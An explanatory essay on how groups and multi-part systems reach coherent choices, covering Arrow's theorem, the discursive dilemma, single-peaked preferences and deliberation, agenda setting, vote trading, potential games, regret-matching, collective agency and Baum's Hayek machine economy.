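Arrow looked for a procedure that turns members' rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- It works whatever rankings the members have.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- If every member prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences the group always adopts.
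- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how members rank those two options. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

No procedure meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting fails the second condition in Condorcet's example. The Borda count, which with three options gives two points for a first place and one for a second, always produces a ranking but violates independence. Suppose three members rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two B supporters move C to second place, A drops to 6 points and B wins, although no member has changed their ranking of A relative to B.

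The proof that the conditions clash relies on decisive sets. A set of members is decisive if the group always adopts any preference they all share. The third condition makes the whole committee decisive. The proof shows that any decisive set with more than one member contains a smaller decisive set, so some single member must be decisive.

Suppose members 1 and 2 are decisive together. As in Condorcet's example, member 1 ranks the options A, B, C, member 2 ranks them B, C, A, and member 3 ranks them C, A, B. Members 1 and 2 both prefer B to C, so the group ranks B above C. If the group also ranks A above C, it sides with member 1 against the other two. If it doesn't, it must rank B above A, and it sides with member 2 against the other two.

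By independence, the group must decide that pair the same way whenever members rank it like this, whatever they think of the third option. Member 1's control over one pair also extends to other pairs. If member 1 can always get A ranked above C, and everyone prefers C to B, the group must rank A above B even if the other two members disagree. Repeating this step shows that member 1 is a dictator. If members 1 and 2 were not decisive together, the same argument applied to all three would show that member 3 is the dictator.

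Harsanyi's weighted sums avoid this result because they use the strength of preferences. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

### A weaker condition leads to vetoes

One of Arrow's reasons for requiring transitivity was that a group's choice shouldn't depend on the path taken to reach it. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that transitive strict preferences are enough for this, even if the group's ties are not transitive.

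Allan Gibbard had already proved what this would allow. If a procedure meets Arrow's other conditions, some of the members must form an oligarchy. The group prefers X to Y whenever all the oligarchs do, and it never prefers X to Y if any oligarch prefers Y. The result first appeared in Gibbard's term paper for a Harvard seminar that Arrow, John Rawls and Amartya Sen taught in 1968–1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

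John and David, who could each veto a change of pizza, are an oligarchy of two. The pairs they left unranked count here as ties. If all three of Condorcet's members are oligarchs, A, B and C all tie, which removes the cycle but still leaves the committee without a choice.

### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent court

Groups also have to agree on facts and reasons, and majority votes on these can contradict each other even without a cycle. Suppose three judges disagree about a case in which the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

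| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always avoid this "discursive dilemma" while accepting any consistent opinions, treating all judges equally and settling every question by the same rule. The court can still avoid it by giving up one of these conditions.

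| Procedure | Verdict | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and deduce the verdict | Liable | Overrules two of the three judges on the verdict |
| Vote only on the verdict | Not liable | Leaves the court without agreed reasons to guide later cases |
| Require unanimity | None | Leaves all three questions open |
| Let one judge decide | That judge's | Ignores the other two |
| Vote in sequence, with earlier answers binding later ones | Depends on the order | Lets whoever sets the order choose the verdict |

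Voting on the premises also tempts judges to misreport their views. Judge 2 thinks the defendant isn't liable and could secure that verdict by insincerely voting that the contract was invalid.

### Putting the options on a line

Even if no procedure gives consistent choices for every set of rankings, a group might still choose consistently if its members' rankings are alike in certain ways. Duncan Black found such a condition in 1948. A group's preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the options on a line so that each member has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it on either side. The members don't need to have the same favourite.

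Suppose Condorcet's members are choosing a power station.

| Member | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coal, gas, wind | Coal, gas, wind |
| 2 | Gas, wind, coal | Gas, wind, coal |
| 3 | Wind, coal, gas | Wind, gas, coal |

At first, coal beats gas, gas beats wind and wind beats coal. The options can't be arranged on a line that fits these rankings, because the middle option on a line can't be anyone's last choice, and here each option is somebody's last choice. Then the members discuss the costs and agree to arrange the options from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive, as coal, gas, wind. Member 3 cares most about clean air and realises that gas should therefore come second. Gas now beats both coal and wind, and wind beats coal. This makes gas a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one in a two-way vote.

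Black proved that with an odd number of members and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always produces a ranking with the median member's favourite at the top. That favourite beats any option to its right, because the median member and everyone further left prefer it, and together they are a majority. It beats any option to its left by the same reasoning.

When a group has an even number of members, ties can make its majority choices inconsistent. If one member ranks the options C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A, their preferences fit the line B, C, A. Votes between A and B and between B and C are tied, yet both members prefer C to A. In 1980, Hervé Moulin solved this by adding an imaginary voter with a fixed ranking that fits the line.

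### Does discussion move people onto a line?

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, and fills in the same questionnaire before and after. Participants ranked options on 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and Australia's head of state. Each poll had 132 to 343 participants.

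List and colleagues measured how close a group was to single-peakedness by finding the line that fitted the most people and calculating the percentage who fitted it.

| How much public attention the issue had received | Number of issues | Fitted the best line before | Fitted it after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 7 | 48.6% | 62.7% | +14.1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | 42.4% | +11.6 |
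| A lot | 3 | 75.1% | 74.5% | −0.6 |

The largest change was in New Haven, where participants discussed whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. The percentage who fitted the best line rose from 52% to 80%, but first choices stayed about as divided. The most popular option was the first choice of 48 people at the start, and a different option led with 51 at the end. Agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues.

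The change was also larger among people who had learned more. On the ten issues with factual questions, the increase averaged 14.7 points for participants who scored high at the end, compared with 5.2 for the rest. An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that the discussion itself caused the increase. Half of the participants discussed tax sharing first and half discussed it second, and in each group most or all of the increase came around the time they discussed it.

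However, all 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend, so the discussion had no cycle among the leading options to remove. List and colleagues show that the discussion moved people towards a condition that makes cycles less likely. It also changed which option won on eight of the issues.

Expecting a whole group to rank options along a single dimension may be unrealistic. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) describes the objection that members must pick the same dimension, put every option in the same place on it, and rank the options by distance from their own preferred position. Someone who accepts the arguments for both cheap power and clean power may want a balance between them, which adds a second dimension.

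### When discussion creates a cycle

People who discuss a question may just move towards the opinions they hear instead of looking for a common dimension. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated such discussions in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* and found that the discussions tend to create inconsistent group preferences when members are strongly biased towards their own opinions.

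In the model, members take turns announcing their rankings. After each announcement, every listener adopts the ranking that minimises

b × (distance from own ranking)² + (1 − b) × (distance from announced ranking)²,

where b is the listener's bias. One way to measure distance is to count the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders.

Suppose the bias is 0.8, and someone who ranks the options C, B, A hears the ranking A, B, C. The two rankings disagree on all three pairs. Keeping the old ranking scores 0.2 × 3² = 1.8, while switching one pair scores 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.6, which is lower, so the listener switches one pair. If the rankings disagreed on only two pairs, keeping the old ranking would score 0.8 and switching one pair would score 1.0, so the listener would keep the old ranking.

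Discussion can create a cycle. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 rank three options ABC, BCA and CBA. These preferences are single-peaked, and the majority ranking is BCA. Member 1 speaks first, announcing the exact reverse of member 3's ranking. Member 3 responds by moving one step, to either BCA or CAB, which score equally well. If member 3 chooses CAB, the committee has Condorcet's cycle. The cycle persists because these members respond only to rankings that differ from their own on all three pairs, and no two members now differ that much. Less stubborn listeners would also respond to rankings that differ on two pairs, and the group would reach agreement.

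Sahrani repeated the simulations with 51 members and three options. Discussion removed all cycles when the bias was below 0.73. Between 0.73 and 0.85, groups that began without a cycle could end with one. This instability appeared when Sahrani measured distance by counting pairs, and Sahrani doubts that we can learn much about real discussions from a result so sensitive to the choice of measure.

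Cycles almost disappear when some members get a lot of deference and others get less, but the order of speaking then affects the result. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, gave each speaker a random amount of influence. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was the closest to the group's final ranking, or tied for closest, about 36% of the time, compared with about 8% for members who neither spoke first nor had the most influence. So discussion may give a group a consistent ranking, but a different first speaker could have led to a different one.

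Sahrani also built a model in which members average each other's opinions, giving more weight to people they trust. Cycles became rarer as the simulated discussion went on. But when Sahrani compared the model with data on 247 participants in America in One Room, a deliberative experiment, it predicted far too much agreement. Assuming that nobody would change their mind gave better predictions of individuals' final views.

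*Iterative Deliberation via Metric Aggregation* (2021) finds settings in which repeated voting fails to bring members together, even under the optimistic assumption that everyone moves slightly towards the winner after each vote. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) models agents that keep adjusting to each other. If comparisons between options have no ties once each agent is weighted by its influence, only a Condorcet winner can draw the whole group towards it. If the weighted comparisons form a cycle, no option can.

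### How often real votes go round in circles

Cycles are rare in public elections. *BallotRank* (2026) examines 538 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates, and all but two had a Condorcet winner. By comparison, if every ranking of three candidates were equally likely, a large electorate would have no Condorcet winner about 9% of the time.

Among 22,309 polls on a free website where anyone can set up a vote, only 73.62% had a Condorcet winner. Many of the others may have had ties instead of cycles, since these polls tend to be small. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options.

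Majority choices in elections may be usually consistent partly because parties and campaigns give voters a familiar line on which to place the candidates. But when three members divide a fixed sum by majority vote and each wants as much as possible, any division can be beaten by another that gives two of them more and the third less.

### Whoever sets the agenda

When there is a cycle, the order of voting decides the result, so the chair can pick the winner by saving it for the last vote. If Condorcet's committee votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, it chooses C. If it starts with B against C, it chooses A, and if it starts with A against C, it chooses B.

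A chair can gain even more when members vote on how to divide money. Suppose three members have $30 each, and the chair proposes a series of new divisions and keeps whatever is left over. Each member votes for any proposal that gives them more than they have now.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Chair | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $30 | $30 | $30 | $0 | – |
| First proposal | $45 | $45 | $0 | $0 | 1 and 2 |
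| Second proposal | $0 | $50 | $10 | $30 | 2 and 3 |
| Third proposal | $10 | $0 | $20 | $60 | 1 and 3 |

After three majority votes, every member is poorer and the chair has $60.

In 1976 Richard McKelvey studied majority votes on policies that vary in at least two ways, such as a tax rate and a defence budget, where each member prefers policies closer to their own ideal. He proved that a chain of votes leads from any policy to any other, including ones that everybody dislikes, unless the members' ideals are balanced so precisely that some policy can't lose to any other. So adding a second dimension usually removes the stability that Black found on a line.

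McKelvey's theorem shows that these chains exist, but a chair can use one only if the chair controls what comes to a vote and the members don't look ahead. If the members in the table knew all three proposals in advance, members 1 and 2 would accept the first proposal and reject the second, because accepting the second would lead to the third. They would each keep $45, and member 3 would get nothing.

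### Trading votes

Members can also make deals with each other. Suppose a committee of three is voting on two separate proposals, X and Y, which would affect the members as follows.

| Member | If X passes | If Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +5 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 |

Without a deal, both proposals fail by two votes to one. But member 1 can vote for Y in exchange for member 2's vote for X. Both proposals then pass, and members 1 and 2 each gain 4 while member 3 loses 12.

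The majority's preferences here form a cycle. Members 1 and 2 prefer passing both proposals to passing neither, members 2 and 3 prefer passing neither to passing X alone, and members 1 and 3 prefer passing X alone to passing both. Yet the trading stops after one deal, because member 2 then holds two of the three votes on Y and members 1 and 3 can't block it.

In 2019 Alessandra Casella and Thomas Palfrey proved that vote trading can always reach a stable allocation of votes, where no further trade would benefit everyone involved in it. This is true for any number of members and yes-or-no issues, as long as each member's view of one issue doesn't depend on how the other issues are decided. If every worthwhile trade has some chance of being the next one, the committee is certain to reach a stable allocation eventually.

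If any set of members can trade, the result also leaves no possible Pareto improvement. This does little to protect member 3, whose loss in the example is larger than the other two members' combined gains. When there is a Condorcet winner, trading always leads to it with three members or two issues, but in larger cases the committee may end up with an outcome that a majority would like to replace.

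Casella and Palfrey also let people trade votes in a laboratory. Participants' holdings moved towards stable allocations, and the theory broadly predicted what each person held at the end. It was less successful at predicting the individual trades.

### Members who misstate their rankings

All of these procedures depend on what members report, and members may have reasons to lie. In the Borda count above, where A beat B by one point, the two B supporters can make B win by pretending to like C better than A. If the A supporters expect this, they can pretend to like C better than B. A then wins with 6 points, but C, which everyone actually likes least, comes second with 5.

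Suppose a voting rule always picks a single winner and at least three options can win. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that, unless the rule is a dictatorship, a member can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking. A committee's votes can therefore form a consistent ranking that doesn't reflect what its members want.

Single-peaked preferences again offer a solution. If the group picks the median of the members' reported favourites, someone whose favourite is to the left of the median can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of it. That moves the median further from what they want, so they gain nothing by lying.

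However, the discussion that is supposed to produce such preferences has the same weakness. Sahrani proves that Rafiee Rad and Roy's procedure can reward members for announcing false rankings, because listeners move their own rankings towards the ones they hear. The temptation to lie may be weaker among real people, who have to argue for the rankings they announce and may be less convincing when they don't believe them.

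## When do agents that adapt to each other end up pursuing one goal?

Members can shape a group's choices without voting or discussion. Commuters pick a route after seeing how long yesterday's took, and shops change their prices when a rival does. Through these separate responses, the group sometimes ends up pursuing a single goal, though possibly one that no member would have chosen.

### Four drivers and two roads

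In game theory, a game is any situation in which each member picks an action and everyone's actions together determine each member's payoff. The members are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them could do better by changing only their own action. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined a potential game as one with a single function P, the potential, that tracks everyone's incentives. Whenever one member changes their action and the others don't,

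change in that member's payoff = change in P.

Suppose four people drive to work every morning. The old road always takes 41 minutes. The new road is narrow, and each trip on it takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars using it, so two cars take 20 minutes each. All four start on the old road and switch one at a time.

| Cars on the new road | Minutes on the new road | Minutes the latest driver saves by switching | Potential | Minutes all four save in total |
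|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 52 | 42 |
| 3 | 30 | 11 | 63 | 33 |
| 4 | 40 | 1 | 64 | 4 |

The potential is the running total of what each driver saved by switching. Each switch that benefits a driver raises it, and there are a finite number of ways to divide four cars between two roads, so the drivers must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium. They can't cycle like Condorcet's committee, because that would bring the potential back to an earlier value.

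However, the drivers stop adapting at a bad outcome, where all four spend 40 minutes on the new road. If they took turns, with two cars on each road every day, each would average 30.5 minutes. But a driver whose turn it was to take the old road could save 11 minutes by taking the new one instead.

The drivers also have to switch one at a time. If two drivers share one of two identical roads and both move to the empty one every morning, they will keep slowing each other down forever.

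A theorem in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) helps to explain why the end point can be so poor. The paper splits a game into component games, each with its own set of active members, whose actions affect the payoffs. The whole game has a potential exactly when, in every component, all the active members get the same payoff, and the potential is the sum of these shared payoffs. The potential therefore leaves out any harm one member does to another that is the same however the other acts. Ann and Bob were playing a potential game, in which each did better by keeping a veto whatever the other did. Keeping a veto gains its owner an expected $4.50 and costs the other person $5.50. Only the $4.50 enters the potential, so the potential is highest when both keep their vetoes, although each then expects $5 instead of the $6 they would expect if both gave them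 up.

### Paying members for what they add

A designer who controls the members' rewards can choose the potential. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe a way to do this that researchers now call a difference reward. Each member receives the group's score minus what the score would have been without that member's contribution:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

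Here G is the group's score, z is everyone's actions, z₋ᵢ is the actions of everyone except member i, and cᵢ is a fixed default action for member i, such as staying at home. Member i's action doesn't affect the second term, so when member i changes its action, its reward changes by the same amount as the group's score. This makes G a potential.

For example, three salespeople work for one company. The northern town will buy $90 of goods in total and the southern town will buy $20, however many salespeople visit each. The company could credit each salesperson with an equal share of sales in the town they visit, or with a difference reward.

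| Where they go | Total sales | Equal share of the town's sales | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 north | $90 | $30 each | $0 each |
| 2 north, 1 south | $110 | $45 each in the north, $20 in the south | $0 each in the north, $20 in the south |
| 1 north, 2 south | $110 | $90 in the north, $10 each in the south | $90 in the north, $0 each in the south |

With equal shares, all three go north, because anyone who went south would get $20 instead of $30. With difference rewards, each of them would get nothing in the north, because the town would have bought just as much from two people. So one of them goes south for $20, which raises total sales by $20.

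The default can be any action. If we make the old road the default for the four drivers, the difference reward works like a toll. The third driver to join the new road saves 11 minutes but delays the two already on it by 10 minutes each. The reward for joining is therefore −9, so the driver stays on the old road. This leaves two cars on each road, which is the best division.

Giving every member the whole group's score as its reward would also make that score the potential. Tumer and Wolpert object that members of a large group would struggle to learn from such a reward, because everyone else's actions affect it too. They tested this on the problem of choosing which of 100 faulty measuring devices to average so that the errors cancel out. A simple learning program for each device decided whether to include it. Programs that received the group's score had difficulty learning. The best results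 came from a variant that subtracts the group's average score over all the moves a member could have made, instead of the group's score under one default move. With 1,000 devices, this variant outperformed a simple search by up to a factor of 20.

Difference rewards require someone who can work out what would have happened without each member. They also need not add up to the group's score. When two salespeople go north and one goes south, the company sells $110 of goods but credits its staff with a total of only $20. And the members end up pursuing the designer's goal, whatever they would have wanted for themselves.

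### Learners who chase each other

Many games have no potential, and often nobody can set the rewards. Suppose three cafés stand around a square. Ann wants to be in the same café as Bob, while Bob wants to be in the next café clockwise from Ann's. Each scores 1 in each round where they get their wish.

In 1964 Shapley used a game of this form to show that reasonable learners may never settle. Each player assumes that the other will keep choosing each café as often as in the past, and picks the best response. If both start at café 1, Bob moves to café 2, Ann follows him, Bob moves to café 3, and so on round the square. Each move takes longer than the last because there is more past play to outweigh. If the players move only when another café looks strictly better, they stay at the first seven pairs of cafés for 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19 and 29 rounds. Later stages grow by about half each time, so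 the latest stage always makes up a large part of the record, and even the players' long-run averages never settle.

This game has no potential, because a potential would have to rise with every move around the circle and yet return to its starting value. But Ann and Bob together do better by circling than in the game's only Nash equilibrium. When they circle, one of them scores in every round, for a combined one point per round. In the equilibrium, each picks a café at random and scores only a third of the time.

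They could get the same benefit from a referee who picks one of the six combinations in their circle at random and privately tells each of them where to go. If Ann hears "café 1", Bob is equally likely to be at café 1 or café 2, so disobeying can't improve her even chance of scoring. The same is true of Bob. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, each member knows how the referee picks the instructions and has no reason to disobey their own as long as the others obey theirs.

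Learners can approach this kind of equilibrium without a referee. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) proposed a rule called regret-matching. Suppose Ann has just been to café 1, which she has chosen in 10 of the 20 rounds so far. Bob was at café 1 in three of those ten rounds, café 2 in six and café 3 in one. If she had gone to café 2 each time instead, she would have scored six points rather than three, or 0.15 more per round over the 20 rounds. This missed gain is her regret. Her chance of switching to café 2 is the regret divided by a fixed number, so it is 3% if that number is 5. She has no chance of switching to café 3, where she would have scored less, so the rest of the time she stays at café 1.

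This test is stricter than the one for traders in a market, whose regret is measured against a single fixed strategy, because Ann asks the question separately for each café she has been to. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if everyone follows the rule, the frequencies of their joint actions almost surely approach the set of correlated equilibria. Each member needs to know only their own payoffs and what everyone has done.

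The frequencies approach a set, though, and may keep moving around near it. Many other no-regret methods guarantee even less. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) explain that researchers usually prove only that average play approaches a "coarse" correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, before hearing any instruction, members prefer committing to obey the referee over committing to one fixed action, but they might want to disobey a particular instruction once they hear it. Play can meet this standard on average while being periodic or even chaotic from day to day.

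A correlated equilibrium does not give the members a common goal either. In Ann and Bob's veto game, the only correlated equilibrium is for both to keep their vetoes. If they followed the regret-matching rule, they would learn to keep their vetoes, even though this makes them both worse off.

### Why no rule always reaches equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, traced failures like Shapley's to what the members know. They call an adjustment rule uncoupled if each member responds to its own payoffs and the others' behaviour, but not to the others' payoffs. They proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule always leads to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one.

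One proof uses three players who each choose left or right. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses left or right with equal probability.

1. Suppose the first player chooses left 51% of the time and the others stay at 50%. With a small change to the third player's payoffs, this would be the only equilibrium of a slightly different game. A rule that always reaches equilibrium would have to leave the first player at 51% in that game.
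2. The first player can't see the third player's payoffs, so an uncoupled rule must also leave the first player at 51% in the original game.
3. The same argument applies to the other two players, so none of them corrects a small error of their own.
4. To a first approximation, a small cloud of starting points around the equilibrium therefore keeps its volume as the players adjust. It can't shrink to a point, so if it contracts in one direction it must spread in another, away from the equilibrium.

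Some uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium when a member's own payoffs reveal something about the others', as in a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Randomness also helps. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that members who experiment at random and remember only the last two periods can find an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if one exists. Simpler rules than this fail in some games, but *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when there are many players, one of them succeeds in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have such an equilibrium.

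Members who know each other's payoffs can fail too. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) considers any continuous, deterministic rule under which members in a Nash equilibrium stay there. Convergence here requires some continuous quantity to keep falling until the members reach equilibrium. The paper gives a two-player game in which no such rule converges from every starting point.

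Each player in this game has three actions, and the equilibria form a closed loop within the space of possible strategies. A rule that converged would in effect shrink the whole space onto the loop. But the loop has a hole in it and the space doesn't, so the space can't be shrunk this way without tearing, just as a drumskin can't be shrunk onto its rim.

The game is a special case, because a tiny change to its payoffs will usually break up the loop. When a game's equilibria are isolated points, a simple rule works: pick one and move straight toward it. But someone has to find that equilibrium first, and no known method does this quickly for every game. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that such a method would exist if members could reach equilibrium in every game by rules that are easy to compute at each step.

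Settling for an approximate equilibrium doesn't always avoid the problem. Milionis and colleagues showed that a similar result holds for the original game and all games sufficiently close to it, if members must also stay put at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem doesn't apply to random rules. Members who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, but this could take an extremely long time.

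### When a group counts as one agent

Members who reach an equilibrium may still each be pursuing their own payoff. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test for whether a group acts as one agent. It compares a model that includes every member with a simpler one that replaces them with a single rational agent. A dictionary translates the members' actions into the single agent's actions, and changes in the members' circumstances into changes in the agent's. The group passes if both models predict the same behaviour now and after every change the dictionary covers. The test includes these changes because a single agent that matches the group's past behaviour might still respond differently to new incentives.

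Without a further condition, anything would pass the test. We can describe even a stone as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes and so never makes a mistake. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in some circumstances.

Two members can share exactly the same utility and still fail. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1, and both get the following payoff.

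| | Second member chooses 0 | Second member chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First member chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First member chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent who controlled both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But if each member only responds to what the other is doing, the pair can also get stuck at 0 and 0, where changing alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. The two-member model therefore allows a result that the single-agent model rules out. A difference reward wouldn't help, because it still penalises whoever moves first.

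The members pass if each chooses as though the other will adapt. Each then sees that choosing 0 yields a payoff of at most 1 and choosing 1 yields 2, so both choose 1. Whether they form one agent therefore depends on how they reason as well as what they want.

Two agents with different goals can together behave like one agent pursuing a single goal. In an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards, the critic's goal is to predict the reward for each action, and the actor's goal is to pick the action that the critic rates highest. If the critic correctly predicts rewards of 0.3 for one action and 0.6 for another, the actor picks the second. Together they act like one agent maximising reward, even though neither has that goal.

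Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a group comes to passing. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. For comparison, they also made predictions that ignored the change in preferences.

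| How each country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when ignoring the change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises its citizens' total utility, with payments that make honest reporting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Lets a randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first rule had to do well, because a sum of the citizens' utilities has the same mathematical form as the utility that the researchers gave each country. The median's small error is more informative, since nothing guaranteed it. Under the third rule, each country's behaviour depends on who is in charge, and treating the country as an agent gave a larger error than ignoring the change. Part of that error may come from the neural network that learned the dictionary, because the dictionary is harder to learn when the results are random.

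The models in these examples describe equilibria, not the learning that might lead to them. They can show that two members would act as one agent once they had settled on 1 and 1, but not whether the members would ever get there from 0 and 0. They also can't represent Ann and Bob's pursuit of each other around the square, which never reaches an equilibrium.

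## Can competing parts of one mind or program become coherent?

A child playing with blocks may want both to make the tower taller and to knock it down. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, used this example in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which argued that a mind consists of many simple parts, none of them intelligent by itself. One part builds, another wrecks, and both belong to a larger part for playing, which competes with parts for eating and sleeping. If the builder and the wrecker conflict for too long, the part for playing loses control and the child goes off to find food. Parts that settle their disputes can therefore stay in control for longer.

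### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie treats a person's present and future selves as the competing parts. Ainslie (2005), in *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, rejects the conventional theory that a governing ego values the future consistently until an appetite interferes. He argues that people and animals naturally discount a reward in rough proportion to its delay. In the usual formula, a reward of A after a delay of D days is worth

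A/(1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* gives the example of someone with a k of 0.003 who can have $450 now or $900 in a year. The $900 is worth about $430 to them today, so they take the $450. If both payments were a year further away, they would be worth $215 and $282, and the person would plan to wait. When the time came, they would take the $450 after all. Groups whose members differ in patience are present-biased in the same way.

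Now suppose the person faces this choice today and again in each of the next two years, and expects to repeat whatever they choose today.

| Choice | Value today of taking $450 | Value today of waiting for $900 |
|---|---|---|
| This year's | $450 | $430 |
| Next year's | $215 | $282 |
| The year after's | $141 | $210 |
| All three | $806 | $922 |

Treating today's choice as a precedent makes waiting more attractive. This wouldn't happen to someone who discounted by the same percentage every year, because both options in each later choice would shrink by the same proportion.

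Nothing forces the later selves to follow the precedent. In Ainslie's account, people predict what they will do from their past behaviour, so giving in today makes them expect to give in again. Taking the $450 today is worth only $20 more than waiting, so it is a net loss if it lowers the chance of waiting on each of the two later occasions by more than about 15 percentage points. The bargain is therefore self-enforcing, much as Ann and Bob could keep their agreement about vetoes if they expected enough further rounds.

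But a person who is sure of giving in next year whatever happens has no reason to wait today. Waiting and giving in can both become self-sustaining habits, and Ainslie accepts in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that we can't predict a unique preference from the incentives alone. Two people with the same discounting parameter k may behave differently because one has a record of keeping resolutions. A person can protect a good record by calling today an exception, such as a birthday, but too many exceptions will destroy the precedent.

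*A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006) lists three predictions of hyperbolic discounting that experiments have confirmed. Preferences reverse as the smaller reward gets close, people and animals will commit themselves early to prevent this, and they are less impulsive when they choose a whole series of rewards at once. On the last point, the systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* found four experiments, three of which had positive results. Two of them compared three groups. One group chose freely each time, and another made a single binding choice for the whole series. The experimenters told the third group that their first choice would usually predict their later ones, but left them free to change. This suggestion made people more patient than free choice did, and the binding choice made them more patient still.

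The forced series is weak evidence for bargaining, because the experimenters did the binding. The suggestion comes much closer to what Ainslie describes, though some participants may have taken it as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

### Programs that buy control from each other

The parts of a computer program can bargain by actually paying one another. In the 1980s the computer scientist John Holland designed systems of if-then rules that bid for the right to post messages on a shared board. A winning rule paid its bid to the rules whose messages had triggered it. Holland called this the bucket brigade, because the final reward passed back along the chain of rules like buckets along a line of people. He meant it to reward early steps that are useful but earn nothing by themselves.

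Eric Baum redesigned the system in the 1990s and named it the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version in which small programs take turns controlling the whole problem.

1. Each program estimates the value of the position that its actions would produce. It bids this amount, or all its money if it has less.
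2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and takes control.
3. It acts, keeps any reward that the problem pays out, and collects the next winner's bid.
4. A program that becomes rich enough creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy some starting capital and takes a share of its profits. The system deletes any program whose money falls below its starting capital.

Suppose three programs together solve a puzzle that pays $10.

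| Program | Pays for control | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4 | $7 from the second | $3 |
| Second | $7 | $9 from the third | $2 |
| Third | $9 | $10 from the puzzle | $1 |

If a rival can do the second program's job, it will bid more than $7, so the first program's profit will rise and the second's will shrink. Baum explains in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that prices come to estimate future reward in this way. A program that pays $7 and then makes the position worse can only sell it for less, so it loses money and disappears.

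This depends on three rules: everything must have an owner, trades must be voluntary, and money must be conserved, so that whatever one program pays, another receives. Under these rules, if the existing programs make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the total reward that the programs receive from outside.

Holland's system broke the first rule because many of its component rules were active at once and usually shared the reward. For example, the third program might be certain to solve the puzzle until another program joins in at the last step. The newcomer gets half of any reward and lowers the chance of success to 80%. If the reward is $10, the newcomer gains $4 on average, while the system as a whole loses $2.

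Baum and Durdanovic also broke the rules deliberately. When programs could create money, they learned to do that instead of solving problems. When money drained away too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs. In another test, the system picked the winner with probability proportional to its bid, so the owner of the problem could lose control even with the highest bid. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks.

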